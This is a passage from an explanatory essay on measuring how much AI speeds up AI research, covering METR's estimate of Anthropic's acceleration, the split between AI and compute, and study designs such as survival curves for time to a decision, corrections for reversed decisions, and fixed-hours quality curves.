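Another approach is to measure what the laboratory produces instead of counting experiments. METR did this in its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, using the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

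Unlike a count, this measure doesn't rise with useless code or uninformative experiments. But the estimate depends on how METR analysed the scores. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the difference between 1.4 and its original estimate. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models are.

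The shape of the trend is also uncertain. dprkay (2026) replotted the scores in *dprkay's Shortform* and found they also fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate. A jump caused by building a bigger model would not be a lasting increase in the pace of research.

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica reports that METR is confident the acceleration isn't explained by faster growth in training compute, but METR thinks other factors probably contributed more in late 2025. Outsiders might not find a clear answer even without Anthropic's redactions, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, according to METR.

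In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that AI's share is below 50%. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a company whose researchers become faster has good reason to buy more of it for experiments. Tadepalli uses Redwood Research's rough model, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI doubles the effective labour and the company also doubles its compute for experiments, progress doubles. AI alone would have made progress 46% faster, and compute alone 37% faster. The remaining 17 points of the gain exist only because both grew together, so they can't be credited to either one alone.

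If Anthropic bought the compute only because AI had made it worth buying, one could even credit AI with the whole gain. How much of the gain is credited to AI matters for Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly due to AI and not to compute or other inputs. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

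### Why the total can't be divided

Dividing the gain among ideas, design and interpretation is even harder. Suppose the speed of progress depends on the three multiplied together, and AI has doubled that speed. Benchmark scores would be the same whether AI had doubled the value of the ideas and done nothing else, improved each of the three by 26% (1.26³ ≈ 2), or improved none of them and just fixed broken jobs faster.

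The third possibility is plausible. OpenAI's staff say that coding agents are especially good at troubleshooting its research systems. Attendance has fallen at the office hours that several teams held for researchers with broken experiments, and one team has stopped holding them.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, from deciding what to work on to communicating findings. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of it. This suggests that AI mostly helps with carrying out research, but the breakdown measures the amount of text, not its value. For example, advice to abandon a project fits in one sentence, while the code to continue it might run to thousands of lines.

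Because the benchmarks mostly consist of well-specified tasks, the scores might also hardly move if AI helped researchers build models with better scientific judgement.

A laboratory could learn more by randomly assigning teams to use AI only for choosing experiments, only for interpreting them, for both or for neither, with the same compute for each team. It would need to measure the outcome separately for each team, such as the number of experiments that changed a decision or the time the team took to reach a decision. The capability index wouldn't work as the outcome because all the teams contribute to the same models.

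## How can time be measured when a research task has no fixed end?

Experimenters can time open-ended research by choosing an endpoint. They can measure how long people take to reach a decision, such as dropping a project, with and without AI. They can also give everyone the same number of hours and compare the quality of the work done with and without AI.

### Time to a decision

Time to a decision runs from the day a researcher asks a question to the day somebody records a choice to pursue, change or drop a line of work. In the earlier example of the Spanish medical answers, the question might be whether to train the model on more Spanish medical text. The wider project could go on for years, but at some point the team either starts collecting the text or drops the idea.

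Experimenters should write down the question and the date before assigning anyone to a condition. Otherwise, people with AI might pose smaller questions, which are quicker to settle. METR (2026) took a similar precaution in its second trial of programmers, who had to describe each task before learning whether they could use AI for it.

The experimenters also need to define what counts as a decision. A good standard is a written choice that commits resources, such as a researcher's next month or part of the computing budget. "We're leaning towards no" shouldn't count, because a team can stay in that position for months. A question also remains undecided if everyone quietly stops working on it.

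Somebody other than the researcher should record the date of the decision, preferably without knowing who used AI. A fluent explanation from a chatbot can make a researcher feel sure too early and report a decision she hasn't really made. Weekly checks on each team by a project manager would be accurate enough for decisions that take several weeks.

Dates are easier to record than hours of work. Some developers in METR's trial found it hard to log their time because they worked on something else while an AI agent finished the task. But calendar time doesn't reflect the benefit of doing several things at once. Suppose a researcher without AI handles one question at a time and settles each in 10 days. With agents, she handles three at once and settles each in 12 days. Each decision takes 20% longer, but she makes 7.5 decisions a month instead of 3. A study should therefore also report the number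 of decisions per researcher.

### Questions that are still open when the study ends

Some teams won't have decided by the end of the study. Here are invented results from a 30-day study with ten projects in each condition:

| | Days to a decision | Undecided on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 8, 12, 15, 18, 20, 25, 28 | 3 projects |
| With AI | 5, 7, 9, 10, 12, 14, 18, 22, 29 | 1 project |

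If the experimenters leave out the undecided projects, the averages are 18 days without AI and 14 with it, a speed-up of 1.3x. But suppose the three undecided projects without AI eventually take 40, 50 and 64 days, and the one with AI takes 34. The true averages are then 28 and 16 days, a speed-up of 1.75x. Leaving out the undecided projects hid much of the benefit because more of them were done without AI. If AI had instead led some teams to keep adding analyses without deciding, leaving those teams out would have exaggerated the benefit.

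Statisticians call the undecided projects censored, meaning the experimenters know that each took more than 30 days but not how much more. Medical trials have the same problem with patients who are still alive at the end, and researchers handle it with a survival curve. Here, the curve shows the share of projects still undecided on each day. It starts at 100% and drops whenever a team decides. The median time to a decision is the day the curve reaches 50%, which is day 20 without AI and day 12 with it. These medians include the undecided projects and won't change however long those projects take.

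Projects can also leave a study early, perhaps because a researcher changes jobs. To allow for this, statisticians update the curve on each day that has a decision, multiplying the share still undecided by:

1 − (decisions that day / undecided projects still in the study)

A survival curve counts a project that leaves the study on day 10 only up to that day. This works only if projects leave for reasons unrelated to how long they would have taken. In METR's trial, some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI. If they gave up on the slowest tasks, a survival curve would still make work without AI look faster than it was.

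### Decisions that don't last

People may decide faster with AI because they decide carelessly. Suppose a larger study finds the same medians, 20 days without AI and 12 with it, but teams later reverse 10% of the decisions made without AI and 25% of those made with it. If each reversal sends the team back to the start, and the new decision takes just as long and is just as likely to fail, then:

time per lasting decision = T / (1 − p)

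Here T is the time to a decision and p is the share of decisions that teams reverse. The result is 20/0.9, or 22.2 days, without AI and 12/0.75, or 16 days, with it. AI therefore makes the team 1.4 times faster, while comparing the medians alone would give 1.7 times. Strictly, T should be the average time, but researchers can't calculate the average while some projects are undecided, so this calculation uses the median.

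The formula also assumes that teams discover their mistakes immediately. Usually they spend some time on the wrong thing first. If each reversal wastes a further D days, the formula becomes:

time per lasting decision = (T + pD) / (1 − p)

When D is 28 days, the teams with and without AI both need 25.3 days per lasting decision. When D is 60 days, the team with AI is slower, at 36 days compared with 28.9. The benefit of faster decisions therefore depends heavily on how quickly mistakes are discovered.

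In drug discovery, that can take years. DIA Global Forum's *Special Section* on AI in the field reports that an AI platform cut the time one company spent finding and selecting drug targets (the molecules in the body that a drug is meant to act on) from 60–80 days to 4–8. This is an example of measuring time to a decision, but it comes from a promotional account of a single project, and the figure doesn't account for targets that later prove wrong.

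Suppose choosing a target takes 70 days without AI and 6 with it, 10% of the targets chosen without AI are wrong, and each wrong target wastes two years of laboratory work before the team chooses again. AI would save time overall only if fewer than about 17% of the targets chosen with it were wrong. Rather than include such later delays, uplift studies of research have tended to time finished tasks, as Brodeur and colleagues did when teams reproduced published results.

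A study that counts reversals has to follow every decision for the same length of time. If it ends on day 90, a team that decided on day 12 has had 78 days to change its mind, while a team that decided on day 20 has had 70, so faster decisions will look slightly worse than they are. Counting only reversals within 60 days of each decision removes this bias.

Counting reversals also misses the mistakes that nobody notices. A team will usually find out that it pursued a bad idea, but may never learn that it dropped a good one. If AI makes people quicker to give up on ideas, the share of decisions they reverse could fall while the decisions get worse. Experimenters could check this by paying somebody to continue a few of the dropped projects, chosen at random.

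### Fixing the hours instead

In a fixed-hours design, everyone works for the same time, so the experimenters don't have to define when the task is finished. METR's November 2026 pilot, run by Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud, used this design to compare Fable 5 with the older Opus 4.6 over eight hours of work on a training script.

Comparing two AI models avoids the problem that damaged METR's second trial of programmers, which was developers' refusals to work without AI. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Another avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

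The trial's results were hard to use. Ten developers from METR's first trial took an estimated 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) distrusted these figures in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, mainly because of the missing developers but also because some people had run several agents at once. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called the method itself "now unreliable".

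METR thought only a minority of developers and tasks were missing, which limits the bias. It considered assigning each developer to work either with or without AI for the whole study. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to take part, and the study would be less able to detect an effect.

When the task is fixed, participants can't leave out the jobs that AI does best. They are also more likely to agree to a single day's work than to months without AI. They have less reason to switch to another job while an agent is running, so their hours are easier to log.

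But if a study counts only active human hours, a participant could start an agent in the evening and collect the results in the morning without adding to the recorded time. Being able to work overnight may be a real benefit of a better model, but participants need the same limits on total time and computing power, or the result will partly depend on who left an agent running.

### From a quality curve to a speed-up

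To turn quality into time, experimenters measure everyone's work at intervals and plot average quality over time for each condition. They then find when the newer model's curve first reached the older model's eight-hour quality. In METR's pilot this happened after about 4.4 hours, which gives the speed-up of 1.8x (8/4.4).

Researchers could also ask how long people with the older model would need to match the final result of people with the newer one. But that would probably take more than eight hours, so they would have to guess how the curve continues. The two methods give the same ratio only if the newer model speeds up the whole task by a constant factor.

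When quality rises slowly over time, a small difference in quality can translate into a large speed-up. Suppose people with the newer model finish an eight-hour session 0.2 points ahead of the other group on a 10-point scale. If their score was rising by 0.6 points an hour, they reached the other group's final score 20 minutes before the end, a speed-up of 1.04x. If it was rising by 0.05 points an hour, they reached it four hours before the end, a speed-up of 2x.

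In real research, many hours of work can bring very little improvement. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, 82 improvements together made training 33 times faster. METR estimated that people had worked about 16 hours for each one-percent gain, The Decoder reports, though METR considers the figure very uncertain. Most of that time went into ideas that didn't work. At that rate, making a program 2% faster takes about 32 hours of work, but a researcher who just needs a working program would hardly notice the improvement. A study should therefore report the final difference in quality alongside the speed-up from AI.

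Flat curves also magnify measurement errors:

error in hours ≈ error in score / points gained per hour

Suppose the curve reaches the target after 4.4 hours, which gives a speed-up of 1.8x (8/4.4), and is rising by 0.1 points an hour. An error of 0.2 points in the target would move the crossing by two hours, so the estimated speed-up could be anywhere from 1.25x (8/6.4) to 3.3x (8/2.4). The range extends further above 1.8x than below it, so random errors tend to push the average estimate up.

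The measured speed-up also depends on the length of the session. If a newer model saves three hours of preparation and doesn't help afterwards, its speed-up is 1.6x in an eight-hour session (8/5) but only 1.08x in a 40-hour one (40/37). A model that makes every hour more productive would keep the same speed-up in longer sessions. Researchers may not be able to distinguish these two kinds of model in an eight-hour study, and research projects usually last much longer than a day.

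A speed-up on one task may also be a poor guide to everyday work. In June 2026, a US export-control order made Fable 5 unavailable for about two and a half weeks, and programmers who had been using it mostly switched to Opus 4.8. According to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-written summary of a paper by Yining Hua of Harvard, Hua compared 297 of these programmers with 8,908 other developers. He estimated that access to Fable 5 raised the share of code changes merged within seven days by 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to 4.3.

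This doesn't contradict METR's pilot, because Opus 4.8 is a later model than Opus 4.6 and the share of changes merged doesn't measure hours worked. Hua also suggests that the older model could already handle most of the tasks developers gave it. In ordinary work, people can spend more time on whatever AI speeds up most, as METR pointed out in its note on definitions of uplift, but they can't do this in a fixed-task study.

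### When raters replace the score

A computer can time a script after every change, but tracking the quality of a research plan over time requires human raters to score each version. A study with two conditions, 20 people in each, eight hourly versions of each plan and five raters per version needs 1,600 ratings. At $25 each, the price in the 2024 study of research ideas, they would cost $40,000. Rating only the final versions would cost $5,000, but wouldn't show how much AI sped up the work.

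Raters should receive the versions in random order, without knowing the hour or the condition each came from. A rater who reads one person's drafts in sequence will expect each to be better than the last and may score later drafts higher for that reason. Ratings are also much noisier than timer readings because experts often disagree. Where the curve is flat, quality changes little from hour to hour, so this noise causes a large error in the estimated hours.

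A more basic problem is that unfinished research may leave nothing to score. A script that has been made faster is useful whenever work stops, but a researcher who reads for five hours and then writes for three has written nothing at the halfway point. If a chatbot gives her a full draft in the first ten minutes, her score will rise at once, even if she hasn't thought about the problem yet. The measured speed-up would then mostly reflect how early people start writing.

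Experimenters could ask everyone to save, each hour, the version they would submit if they had to stop, but this interrupts people and encourages them to write early. A cleaner method is to randomly assign each participant a limit of two, four, six or eight hours, tell them the limit at the start, and collect one finished plan from each. But this requires many more people, since each provides only one point on the curve of quality against time.

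The rating scale alone can flatten the curve. If raters almost never give more than 7 out of 10, both groups' scores will level off near 7 even if the plans keep improving, and a tiny difference in score will look like hours of saved time. Scores can also fall, for example when someone adds a complicated control that raters dislike. The curve may then cross the target score more than once, so the experimenters have to decide beforehand which crossing counts.

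For research plans, the difference in ratings after eight hours is therefore a safer main result than the speed-up. It requires only one version from each person and doesn't depend on the shape of the curve.
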